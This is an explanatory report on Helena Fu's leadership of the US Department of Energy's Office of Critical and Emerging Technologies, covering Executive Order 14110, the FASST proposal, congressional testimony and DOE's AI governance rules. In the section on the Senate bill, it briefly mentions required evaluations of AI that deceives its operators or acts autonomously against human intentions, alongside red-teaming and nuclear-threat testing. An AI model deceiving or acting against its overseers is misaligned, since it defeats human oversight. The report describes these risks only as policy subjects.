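# Helena Fu and the Leadership of the US Department of Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

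## Fu's career and the creation of the office, to December 2023

Helena Fu was the first director of the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) at the US Department of Energy (DOE). The office opened on 12 December 2023 to coordinate the department's work on artificial intelligence, biotechnology, quantum technology and semiconductors, and DOE named Fu its chief AI officer the same day. The two posts mattered beyond energy policy because President Biden had directed DOE six weeks earlier to build tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. DOE later renamed the office, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) found it listed on a new organization chart as the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps.

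DOE's origins help explain why an energy department does such work. It grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission that followed, as Fu told a House committee in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2023). One part of DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), still maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. The department also has 17 national laboratories. Weapons work and physics both need a great deal of calculation, and in late 2023 DOE ran four of the world's ten fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputers, including the fastest, Frontier. Developers train large AI models on the same kind of hardware, and Fu told the committee that DOE's spending on supercomputers had supported the early development of some critical components. The department's 34 user facilities, such as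 particle accelerators and powerful light sources, also supply scientific data that can train models. In Rev's 2023 transcript *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, the opening speaker dates DOE's investment in AI to the 1960s.

Some of DOE's figures about itself are imprecise. Fu put the laboratories' workforce at over 70,000 in December 2023, but at over 40,000 in her September 2024 testimony to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Helena Fu*, 2024). Both figures included support staff.

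### From city planning to research security

Fu has a bachelor's degree in urban studies and planning from MIT and a master's in environmental and natural resource policy from Harvard's Kennedy School. Before entering government, she consulted on federal and state environmental, energy and transportation programs at ICF International, and on planning projects across Asia at AECOM, an engineering firm. According to *Helena Fu*, an early Office of Science biography from the Department of Energy, she also directed AECOM's China Sustainability Center, built a new line of business there, and held fellowships with the city of Milan and the UK Parliament's science office. The department's biographies don't give dates for this period.

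From 2012 to 2018 Fu worked at the US Embassy in Beijing, first as a deputy for clean energy and then as energy attaché and director of DOE's China office. According to her later official DOE biography, *Helena Fu*, she led a team there on energy, science and technology, and nuclear security and nonproliferation, which is nearly the full range of DOE's work. She later told Congress that China was copying the national laboratory system and investing heavily in AI.

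Fu next worked on research security at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Research security means protecting publicly funded research from foreign governments that try to take it or influence it covertly. She co-chaired the interagency subcommittee on the subject. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 had required OSTP to set up that group, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). DOE credits Fu with leading the development of the policy that culminated in National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). This is the department's account of its own official, and the memorandum, issued under the president's authority, does not name its drafters.

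NSPM-33 is mostly a list of instructions to agencies that fund research. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum*, the first Trump administration accused some foreign governments, China by name, of exploiting open American research to avoid the cost and risk of doing their own. Disclosure was the main remedy:

- Lead researchers on federal grants, the officials who run grant programs, and researchers at federal laboratories had to report their affiliations, their other sources of support, their outside positions, and any part in a talent recruitment program sponsored by a foreign government.
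- Peer reviewers and advisory panel members had to report the same things, except for other support.
- Agencies had twelve months to bar their own employees who take part in research from joining such foreign talent programs, though agency heads could grant exemptions.
- Any institution receiving more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support had to certify that it ran a research security program, with elements of cybersecurity, foreign travel security, insider-threat awareness and, where appropriate, export control training.

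People who broke the disclosure rules could lose a job, a grant or their eligibility for federal funding.

Much of this applied to DOE. The disclosure rules covered government-owned laboratories run by contractors, as nearly all of DOE's are, and agencies had to control and track access to federal research facilities. The memorandum also called for agencies to consider extra requirements for research in "critical and emerging technology areas", a phrase later echoed in the name of Fu's office. The administration wanted to protect research while keeping it open, and Fu took a similar position at the House hearing the day after CET's launch. Taylor's *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office* (2023) reports that she argued the United States could not completely cut its research off from the rest of the world.

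Putting research security into practice has been messier than the memorandum suggests. Representative Brian Babin later complained, in remarks that AIP reported, that institutions' replies to a congressional committee showed "significant confusion about expectations, timelines, and enforcement".

Fu moved from OSTP to DOE's Office of Science as director of international science and technology cooperation and "trusted research", a job that combined foreign partnerships with the security questions she had just been working on. She then went to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy, as director for technology and national security, responsible for technology cooperation with allies and partners. By the time CET launched, she had returned to DOE as senior advisor to the under secretary for science and innovation. DOE's biography gives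 no dates for the posts after 2018, so it is hard to say how long she spent in each.

Fu's experience was in getting agencies, scientists and foreign governments to work to a common policy, and her record includes no laboratory or engineering jobs. David Sandalow of Columbia University, a former senior DOE official, thought her background was a good fit and called her "an extremely capable DOE veteran" in an interview for McDonnell's *The US has a new plan for wielding AI to fight climate change* (2023).

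### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order assigns the secretary of energy several tasks with deadlines.

DOE had 120 days to start a pilot program, in coordination with the National Science Foundation, to expand existing training for scientists. The goal was to train 500 new researchers by 2025 to help meet the demand for AI talent.

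Within 180 days, DOE had to publish a report on how AI could improve the planning, permitting and operation of the electric grid. It also had to develop tools for building foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for science and for speeding up environmental reviews. Biden also wanted more outside partners to use DOE's computers. The last of the 180-day tasks was to create an office to coordinate AI and other critical and emerging technologies across DOE's programs and the 17 laboratories.

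For the security work, DOE had 270 days to draw up a plan for AI testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing) and tools to evaluate models, and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed. Biden wanted the tools to assess AI systems' existing abilities and near-term extrapolations of them. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop guardrails to reduce those risks.

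The order mentions the new office in only one line, in a paragraph about climate resilience and clean energy. A different part of the order assigns the weapons-related testing to the secretary and does not mention the office. From the order alone, it would have been hard to predict that CET's director would spend much time on national security.

Fu's other title, chief AI officer, came from a separate section. A chief AI officer has primary responsibility for coordinating an agency's use of AI, promoting AI innovation there and managing the risks. Biden gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 150 days to issue guidance on the role, after which agencies had 60 days to fill it. DOE appointed Fu early, while that guidance was still a draft. The guidance would not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, which is a significant exclusion at a department that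 maintains nuclear weapons.

### The office that came before

DOE had already tried a coordinating office for AI. Rick Perry, energy secretary in the first Trump administration, announced the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) as the "coordinating hub" for AI across the department in a DOE release dated 6 September 2019, *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology*. DOE gave the office's creation date as 5 September in *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE's Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020), which announced that Ingstad had taken over AITO on 4 February 2020. The office reported to Paul Dabbar, then under secretary for science, according to ASME's *Department of Energy Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*.

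AITO at first aimed to make DOE the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI, according to the Department of Energy's *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, a web page archived in December 2020. A later page, the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, describes a more inward-looking vision, in which DOE itself becomes a "world leading" AI enterprise. By then AITO's duties included advocating for program offices, advising on trustworthy AI and expanding partnerships, and it had a program plan for fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

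Just after CET's launch, a DOE spokesperson confirmed that the department had dissolved AITO, as reported in FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office's work transferred to other agency subgroups*. Much of its work went to the Office of Science and the Office of the Chief Information Officer, where Bridget Carper became DOE's responsible AI official. The spokesperson said that recent growth in AI capabilities called for "a dedicated, cross-departmental effort on AI". This is a bit puzzling as a reason for a new office, since Perry had said AITO was for the same thing. CET differed in covering three more technologies and having an explicit presidential instruction behind it, but why DOE did not enlarge AITO instead remains unexplained.

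### The launch

DOE opened CET 43 days after Biden signed the order, within the 180-day limit. It placed the office under the under secretary for science and innovation, whom Fu had been advising, according to the department's press release, which OrangeSlices AI reposted as *DOE Launches New Office to Coordinate Critical and Emerging Technology*. The office was to be DOE's "single point of contact" on the four technologies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the office's mission as using DOE's expertise to solve national problems, coordinating work across programs and laboratories to inform policy, and developing partnerships with industry and universities.

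The release also names ten other parts of DOE with relevant expertise for CET to coordinate, from the Office of Nuclear Energy to the department's intelligence office. Some, including NNSA, answered to other senior officials. Nothing in the release gives CET a budget or the power to direct any of these offices, so it had to rely on persuasion. This seems consistent with Fu's statement to the Senate in 2024 that CET worked "with and through other DOE offices".

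A profile by the Presidential Prayer Team, a group that asks its readers to pray for public officials, says Fu has directed the office since August 2023 (*Helena Fu, Director, Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, Department of Energy*, 2024). DOE's own documents point to December. The launch release describes Fu moving from senior advisor to director of a new office, and her September 2024 slides for a DOE advisory committee, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Department of Energy, 2024), also give December 2023 as the launch date. The executive order calling for an office had not yet been issued in August. Fu may have held a similar title before the launch, since Dabbs, in *DOE launches AI office* (2023), described her on launch day as DOE's "director of critical and emerging technology" who would lead the new office. This is a guess that no DOE document confirms.

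Fu told McDonnell on launch day that DOE's AI resources were scattered and that the department had to get better at making itself known. Her early priorities were AI for nuclear fusion, more energy-efficient supercomputers, testing models for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and wider access to DOE's data. She had no plans to regulate AI. DOE would look for vulnerabilities and possible abuses and report them to other agencies, supplying the "meat and bones of what could go into regulation".

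In a January 2024 interview for The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department* (2024), Fu said CET would do no research of its own and would concentrate on "setting a vision and coordinating across the department". She thought the word "energy" in DOE's name kept people from noticing its other work. She repeated that DOE would do the science and leave regulation to others, and added that it was already working with the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on guardrails for AI models.

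At this early stage, Fu told The Hill that it was hard to say how many AI research projects DOE had, though the department spent a billion dollars a year on technology that enables AI. Asked whether AI would help make more precise weapons, she did not directly say yes or no and talked about speeding up timelines. She said she did "not profess to be an expert" in the technologies and described her expertise as "systems thinking", by which she meant bringing the different parts of the department together.

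## Fu's public case for DOE's role in AI, December 2023 to September 2024

Fu had led CET for one day when she testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023. She argued that AI had become a matter of national power, that companies couldn't manage its risks alone, and that DOE already had much of what the government needed. She made much the same case to the public and the Senate over the next nine months. DOE turned it into a proposal that would have cost about $12 billion, but Congress never passed the bill to authorize it.

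### The House testimony

Fu based her argument mainly on DOE's computers, data and workforce. She told the committee that DOE was the largest producer of both classified and unclassified scientific data, and that its laboratories had cut the energy needed for each calculation 200-fold in two decades. NNSA's laboratories were using AI to analyze critical weapons materials in seconds instead of weeks. She also said that DOE-supported research contributed an average of one new AI method or evaluation technique a day. This figure is hard to interpret because she did not explain what counted as new.

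At least one of Fu's examples seems overstated. She wrote that DOE's AI methods had "enabled" the recent fusion experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that produced a net energy gain. In person, the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reported, she described a smaller role, saying AI had helped scientists learn from experiments and predict when ignition might happen, which saved time and testing costs.

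Fu said three things had changed how the country needed to think about AI. Other governments were investing in it as a national asset, so the United States had to move faster. To keep its lead, the country needed AI systems trustworthy enough for uses like health care and aerospace, where mistakes can have serious consequences. And to protect people's rights and safety, it had to align its investments and policies to address both unintended AI behavior and misuse by people.

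She then gave three reasons why industry couldn't handle the risks alone. Intelligence and national security agencies hold much of the information about threats, so companies can't be fully aware of them. Companies invest according to their markets and customers, and government can help limit the harm to everyone else. American companies also face rival states with a lot of money.

I the point about secret information is the best argument for DOE in particular.

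A company needs help from people who know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether its chatbot gives useful advice on building one, and NNSA's laboratories employ those people. The other two reasons support government action, but that action could just as well be regulation or subsidies from other departments.

Fu also compared the moment to the Manhattan Project, but said that on AI "we are not starting from zero". The comparison fails in a fairly important way, because the government ran the Manhattan Project and owned its results, while private companies, whose "outsized role" Fu acknowledged, were building the leading AI models. Her comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission fits better, since the commission had to promote a technology and control its dangers at the same time.

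On safety, Fu listed what DOE would do under Executive Order 14110. Besides the testbeds and threat evaluations that Biden had ordered, DOE would help with red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful or faulty results. It would also help decide which models and computing clusters companies had to report to the government. NNSA was already working with companies to analyze what their models produced, and DOE was working with the Commerce Department on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, though Fu gave no test results.

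The committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, was more worried about overregulation. She said parts of the order had "started down the path of the European Union", according to the Washington Examiner. Fu agreed that companies needed room to lead, and said DOE should concentrate on training models with scientific data, understanding how "black box" models work, and using models in classified settings.

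### FASST and the Senate bill

By July 2024 DOE had a concrete proposal, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The department pledged to "build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", as reported by Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorize it on 10 July, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The program had four parts:

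- DOE would assemble and clean up large sets of scientific data for training AI, including classified data.
- It would buy and develop energy-efficient computers, along with testbeds for new hardware and software.
- Within three years it would develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security, and set up research on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).
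- It would adapt those models to particular problems in science, energy and security, working with companies, universities and other agencies.

Fu later explained why DOE wanted its own models, in an exchange printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025). Senator Angus King had read out a ChatGPT poem about the committee that included an invented member from Texas. Fu replied that commercial language models learned from the internet, while FASST would use scientific data from sources DOE could trust. She thought this mattered for systems like the electric grid, where an error could cause a blackout. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the senators that preparing the data was the least exciting but most important part of the work.

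The bill also called for at least eight AI centers at the national laboratories, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. At least a tenth of the centers' money would go to education and training, according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024).

A separate program would evaluate AI risks. Besides weapons and malware, it had to cover AI that deceives its operators or acts autonomously against human intentions, which went further than the threats Biden had told DOE to test for. The sponsors oddly defined a foundation model partly by its ability to do things that seriously threaten security or public health, or by how easily it could be modified to do them. Taken literally, the bill directed DOE to build dangerous models, though the sponsors probably didn't intend that.

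The bill would have authorized CET itself, according to Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024). That authorization could have mattered later, because a new administration can more easily rename or close an office that exists only by executive action.

Utility Dive put the budget at $2.4 billion a year for five years. For comparison, DOE's main program for advanced computing research peaked at about $1.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (Das, 2024), an assessment for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Authorization alone would not have provided the money, since Congress normally has to appropriate it separately.

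At an event that July, Fu said the bill "reflects essentially what we think is going to be needed", Axios reported. She also spoke of a "golden moment" for clean energy. Data centers needed a lot of power, and many technology companies had committed to buying clean power available around the clock, so their demand could help pay for new plants.

Manchin's committee sent an amended bill to the full Senate on 21 November 2024, according to the U.S. Senate's reported version. *Department of Energy AI Act* on the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists no later action and no votes, and *Department of Energy AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks the bill as defunct.

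### The Senate hearing

Fu testified to Manchin's committee on 12 September 2024, while the bill was still pending. Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, had been due to testify too but died in a car accident the week before. Fu told the senators that he had come out of retirement to work with her and the laboratories on AI.

Fu closed her written testimony with three principles: government needed its own technical capabilities, because it could not rely on outsiders for energy resilience, scientific leadership and nuclear deterrence; it should work closely with companies and universities; and DOE should coordinate with other agencies. As an example of coordination, she wrote that FASST would support the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that worked on AI testing and standards, with "an independent ability to detect inflection points in model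 capabilities". With that ability, the government could notice a jump in what AI can do without relying on companies to report it.

This had some basis. Fu told the senators that NNSA had been evaluating open and proprietary models since before the executive order, pairing data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts. But DOE was still negotiating its agreement with the institute, and FASST had no authorization. "Independent" was also a strong word. DOE could test public models at any time, but a jump might first appear in a company's unreleased model, and Fu didn't explain how DOE would get access to one.

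Manchin asked whether Congress had given the National Science Foundation (NSF) money to recreate what DOE already did. Fu wouldn't criticize NSF, saying that it trained people and funded university research, while DOE took on problems that needed large facilities and big teams. Manchin later told the witnesses they need not feel "muffled". Das reported that DOE was supplying about 90% of the computing capacity for an NSF pilot program that gave researchers access to AI resources. This supports Fu's claim that the agencies were cooperating, but it also suggests that Manchin was right about which agency had the computing expertise.

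#### China and research security

Manchin displayed a chart that put China at 37% and the United States at 13% in AI, and said it showed how far behind the United States was. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources lists the chart as a ranking by share of high-quality research papers, a much narrower measure than capability. It also showed the United States ahead in quantum computing, 34% to 15%. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures, another witness, said no single metric gave the full picture and that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" on the most capable models, though he thought the Chinese company DeepSeek was very competitive. When Senator John Hoeven asked how to measure who was ahead, Fu called the amount of computation used in training an "imperfect" measure and pointed to NNSA's tests as a better guide.

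Senator John Barrasso pressed Fu on research security, asking why DOE still collaborated with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with military ties. Fu replied that DOE, "as a government agency", had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them. That didn't fully answer his question, because individual laboratory scientists can collaborate without an agreement between institutions. She then described DOE's safeguards: screening of foreign nationals, a matrix for rating the risk of different technologies, and a ban on joining talent programs sponsored by foreign governments. Kaushik thought no taxpayer-funded researcher should work with the seven universities at all, but he also said DOE was ahead of other agencies on research security.

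Barrasso also said that the contractor MITRE had produced an unclassified report on counterintelligence at the laboratories in April 2023, and that the energy secretary had then classified it and refused to release it. He took this as a sign that DOE might be hiding failures. He did not ask Fu about the report during the hearing, but senators could send written questions afterwards, and the committee printed her replies.

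Hoeven worried that foreign scientists would train at the laboratories and take what they learned home. "We can't control where people go," Fu said, though DOE could control what they had access to at the laboratories. She said the laboratories were mostly losing people to companies that paid more. Gleason, who had hired for several teams at Oak Ridge, couldn't think of a case of losing someone to another country.

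#### Data centers and permitting

Senators were at least as concerned about electricity, a main theme of Davidson's (2024) report on the hearing, *Senators question DOE on AI, data center energy use*. Manchin thought the country was "heading for a real calamity". He said it had retired over 90 gigawatts of coal power in a decade and, over the next decade, could lose twice as much power from sources that operators can turn on when needed. When he asked whether the witnesses were concerned about the grid's reliability, Fu said DOE needed to make sure the grid was resilient.

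Fu gave a fuller answer to Senator Catherine Cortez Masto. Data center demand was doubling "from a very low base", she said, and the problem was mainly local. DOE planned to bring utilities, companies and others together in the areas where demand was growing fastest, and was asking about putting data centers on federal land. She said the new demand would arrive within a few years, while many of the technologies DOE was considering would take until about 2030. This is a problem for her "golden moment" argument, because if clean plants arrive years after the data centers, something else has to supply the power in between. Kaushik said DOE's loans and grants were useful but not enough, and cited a seven-year wait to connect large data centers in Virginia.

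The forecasts at the hearing were imprecise. Gleason said that, by many predictions, AI data centers would approach 10% of American energy demand by 2030. Kaushik, citing Gleason, gave the figure as 10% of global demand.

In April 2024, DOE had announced VoltAIc, an initiative to speed up permitting with AI. One of its projects, PolicyAI, was a testbed for using language models in reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, for example to extract data from documents and sort public comments. Fu told the senators that DOE had made millions of pages of old reviews usable by AI and would share them with scientists and companies.

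This was useful groundwork, but far short of Fu's suggestion to the House that AI could potentially cut planning and permitting "from years to weeks". Nine months later the PolicyAI team was still investigating possible uses, and she reported no time saved. Manchin had also complained that power projects were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid, a backlog that faster environmental reviews wouldn't clear. His bill addressed that separately by directing federal energy regulators to write new rules for using advanced computing to speed up connections.

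### Checking the claims

DOE's record in computing is the best-supported part of Fu's case. Das credits Oak Ridge researchers with first proposing a supercomputer built with graphics processors, the chips that now train most large AI models. That proposal led to Titan, completed in 2012. Das also reports that lessons from Frontier went into the machine Microsoft built to train ChatGPT. She is sympathetic to DOE and called the Manchin-Murkowski bill "much-needed", so her support is weaker evidence than a critic's would be. But she also advised DOE to complement companies' work rather than replicate it, and FASST could have done either. Models for weapons work or fusion would have filled a gap, while a general "best-in-class" model might have put DOE in competition with the companies it wanted as partners.

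The rankings that Fu and the senators cited are now out of date. In June 2024 DOE had the two fastest supercomputers in the world, Frontier and Aurora, and was installing a third machine of that class, El Capitan. DOE's computing now also supports the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's program to speed up science with AI.

The size of the workforce is less certain than the speed of the computers, because Fu gave Congress two figures, over 70,000 and over 40,000. The lower figure is safer to use because it also appears in the Senate bill, though the senators may have got it from DOE.

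The two testimonies also differ in what they cover. At the House hearing in December 2023, Fu discussed bias, discrimination and civil liberties. She also described a map of the social and environmental effects of carbon capture projects, and a system that trains AI on medical records without moving them out of the hospitals and other organizations that hold them. None of this is in her written testimony to the Senate, though she mentioned research on privacy technology in answer to a question. The scope of the hearings may explain the difference, since the House hearing ranged widely over AI, while the Senate hearing was about advanced computing and three particular bills.

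## Staff, AI governance and the change of administration, 2024 to January 2025

DOE planned CET as a small office. In March 2024 it requested $5 million and eight federal employees for CET in its *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024). The $5 million was about 0.01 percent of the department's total request of about $51 billion. Congress gave the office no dedicated funding in fiscal year 2024 or 2025, according to a later DOE request, *Critical and Emerging Technology (CET)* (2025).

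### Staff and reporting lines

There is no public count of the people who worked at CET in 2024. The eight posts were only a request. The Department of Energy's *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* web page lists only Fu under leadership. The only other staff member who can be named with confidence is Charles Yang, a policy advisor. Since both worked there, DOE must have paid for the office from other accounts or borrowed staff from elsewhere in the department. It is unclear which accounts it used.

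DOE's 2024 request called for CET to have leads for AI, biotechnology, microelectronics, quantum technology and outside partnerships, each supported by staff on loan from DOE programs or the national laboratories. It included $1.84 million for salaries and benefits and $2.43 million for contractors, research tools and other support.

CET reported to the under secretary for science and innovation, whose offices ran 13 of the 17 laboratories. NNSA's weapons laboratories were outside that chain of command, which was awkward for an office meant to coordinate nuclear threat testing. DOE's deputy secretary had set up an AI Advancement Council to deal with such problems. The under secretaries for science and for nuclear security co-chaired it, and CET was its secretariat. Fu's staff could therefore raise issues with both under secretaries but could not settle disagreements between them.

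### Who was responsible for DOE's own AI

As chief AI officer, Fu also oversaw how DOE itself used AI, a job that got much less attention at the hearings. The rules came from M-24-10, a memo of 28 March 2024 by Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), gave agencies 180 days to publish a plan for complying.

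In its September 2024 plan, DOE called Fu "Acting" chief AI officer, although it had announced her appointment without that word. The reason is unclear, but either of two requirements in Young's memo might explain it. Agencies that already had a chief AI officer had to consider whether that person needed more authority or whether to appoint someone else, and at large departments the post had to be at senior executive level or equivalent. The memo doesn't give an acting officer fewer powers.

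The plan also named Bridget Carper as DOE's responsible AI official. Carper was deputy chief information officer for architecture, engineering, technology and innovation, according to FedScoop, so she worked in the office that ran much of the department's information technology. This division was practical because Fu's office had few people and no systems of its own. But Young barred chief AI officers from delegating the most sensitive decisions, such as whether to exempt a risky system, so Carper could advise Fu on exemptions but not decide them.

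Young also required an AI governance board that met at least twice a year, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members had to include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity, budgets and several other areas. The AI Advancement Council that DOE had described to Congress that month did not meet these requirements because the two under secretaries chaired it. DOE could use an existing body only if that body met the requirements, so the department had to change the council's leadership or use a different board.

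A lot of DOE's AI fell outside these rules. Young exempted national security systems, as well as basic and applied research unless it was meant to produce a particular application for the agency. The legal definition of "agency" she used also excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, including nearly all the national laboratories. How far this exempted the laboratories is debatable, since the memo did cover AI used "on behalf of" an agency. CET described its role more broadly, as leading AI governance across DOE and all 17 laboratories.

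DOE's intelligence office had a separate official in charge of its AI, and Young exempted intelligence agencies from her risk practices. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the intelligence office had met only one of 13 requirements in a law on AI in intelligence work. The main reason was that 11 of the other 12 depended on policies that the director of national intelligence had yet to issue.

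### How DOE had to handle a risky use

Young's memo divided risky AI into two categories. An AI system was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. It was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that seriously affected a particular person's or organization's rights, opportunities or access to government services. Rights-impacting systems needed extra checks, including tests for discrimination and a way for people to appeal.

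Young also listed uses that agencies had to presume were risky. Several are close to DOE's core business, such as controlling safety-critical functions in electric grids or nuclear reactors. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Western Area Power Administration, a part of DOE that transmits electricity, wanted an AI tool to reroute power automatically when a line failed:

1. DOE would presume the tool was safety-impacting, because grid control is on the list. Fu could overrule that presumption only after a documented risk assessment of this particular system, and would have to tell OMB within 30 days.
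2. Staff would write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its expected benefits, the ways it might fail and the quality of its data. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, DOE should not use it.
3. They would test the tool in conditions as close as possible to a working grid. Someone who had not been directly involved in developing it would then review the results.
4. Once the tool was running, DOE would have to monitor it, train the operators and repeat the review at least once a year. Normally a person would oversee its most consequential actions. Rerouting may have to happen too fast for that, in which case the tool would need a fail-safe.
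5. If the tool was already in use and did not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024, DOE had to stop using it, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year or Fu waived a requirement.

Fu could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and a grid operator could plausibly cite it for many kinds of delay. Fu was also supposed to promote AI within the department, which gave her some conflict of interest. As safeguards, Young required Fu to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and DOE to publish a summary with its reasons, unless law or government policy prevented it, but both steps came after the decision.

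PolicyAI, the permitting project, left the process at the first step. DOE's AI governance team reviewed it under Young's rules and decided that it was neither rights- nor safety-impacting, according to *Enhancing NEPA Practice with AI* (Benes, 2024), a presentation by an adviser in DOE's Office of Policy. The developers had used only public documents and concentrated on stages of environmental review where several people would check the work before anyone made a decision. The governance team's decision seems reasonable, because a tool that sorts public comments is hardly the principal basis for approving a power line. It might not hold for later versions, and Benes said the team would update the review as it added features.

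#### The inventory

Each agency also had to publish an annual list of its AI uses. DOE reported 79, of which three (about 4%) were rights- or safety-impacting, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, a summary dated 23 January 2025. The share across the government was 16%.

The low share doesn't show that DOE's AI was unusually safe, because the inventory left out national security systems and most research, which together probably account for DOE's most powerful AI. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. DOE listed roughly 180 uses in 2023, four times as many as the year before. FedScoop's *Increase in Energy's reported AI uses reflects 'enhanced' guidance from White House* reports that DOE attributed the increase to clearer White House guidance. The fall to 79 may also mostly reflect changes in what agencies had to count.

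By 16 December 2024, agencies across the government had identified 227 risky uses of AI, and 206 of them had received extensions to the December deadline, according to the federal *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

### What CET produced in 2024

CET's own output was mostly reports, consultations and coordination. On 1 March 2024 it sought public comments on DOE's duties under Biden's order through the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) Related to DOE's Responsibilities* (2024). It later ran a similar consultation on FASST, which closed on 11 November.

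CET's best-known publication was the report Biden had ordered on AI for the electric grid. CET published it on 29 April 2024, two days after the 180-day deadline, on a Department of Energy page titled *AI for Energy* (2024). The report examined how AI could soon help modernize the grid and cut its carbon emissions. DOE framed the work around an "equitable clean energy economy by 2050", a goal the next administration did not share.

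That month the laboratories published a different report with nearly the same name, Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Energy* (2024). It came out of a series of workshops, and its program committee consisted of three associate directors at Argonne. Benes explained that DOE's report dealt with near-term uses, while the laboratories organized theirs around "grand challenges" for the next ten years. Argonne later called the longer-term study simply "AI for Energy" in *How artificial intelligence can transform US energy infrastructure*, so it is easy to credit CET with the wrong report.

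DOE announced the grid report with several other AI projects in *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Other offices had done some of the work. DOE's cybersecurity office, for example, assessed the risks of AI in energy infrastructure. MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors* lists the four kinds of risk the office considered: accidental failures, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and tampering with the software supply chain. Fu praised the assessment as a "critical contribution".

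In September 2024, Fu showed a DOE advisory committee a list of achievements that included a privacy research network set up with the National Science Foundation, as well as the training, testbeds and threat evaluations that Biden had ordered. The slides present these as the department's work on Biden's order. CET's role was to coordinate that work, while NNSA, for example, did the nuclear evaluations.

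Coordination is hard to measure, and CET may have deserved more credit than its publications alone would earn it. Keeping the laboratories and about a dozen DOE offices to the White House's deadlines takes considerable work, especially without a budget. But there is little public evidence of what would have gone differently without the office.

### After the November 2024 election

After Donald Trump won the election, Fu and Yang discussed the office's prospects in an interview at an energy conference, published by Latitude Media. Trump had said he would revoke Executive Order 14110, the reason CET existed. The office had no appropriation, and the Senate bill to authorize it had not passed, so a new energy secretary could close it without asking Congress. But Trump had also promised American leadership in AI, and CET was working towards much the same goal.

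Fu stressed continuity with the first Trump administration, which had created an AI office at DOE. She called CET "more the growth of that prior effort to technologies beyond AI". CET did build on the earlier office's idea, and this was a sensible thing to tell an incoming administration. But her description overstated the organizational continuity, since DOE had dissolved the earlier office and sent much of its work elsewhere.

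The interviewer also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", an idea then circulating around the transition. Fu said the comparison's scale and urgency resonated with her. She said DOE was used to doing large things quickly, and the country urgently needed to put AI to use and to supply enough power for AI and manufacturing. She had already made the comparison herself in 2023, before the change of administration.

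Yang argued more specifically for a government program, saying that companies were concentrating on large language models and had invested less in the kinds of models that science needs. He was most excited about automated laboratories, where AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. He expected the public sector to combine the models, robots and scientific equipment needed to build them. He thought DOE would build different models from industry's, for different purposes, and so would not compete with it.

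The argument is stronger for the equipment than for the models. DOE owns many of the large scientific instruments, and few companies would build a particle accelerator to get training data. But companies do build scientific models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold did, however, depend on public data that scientists had spent decades collecting.

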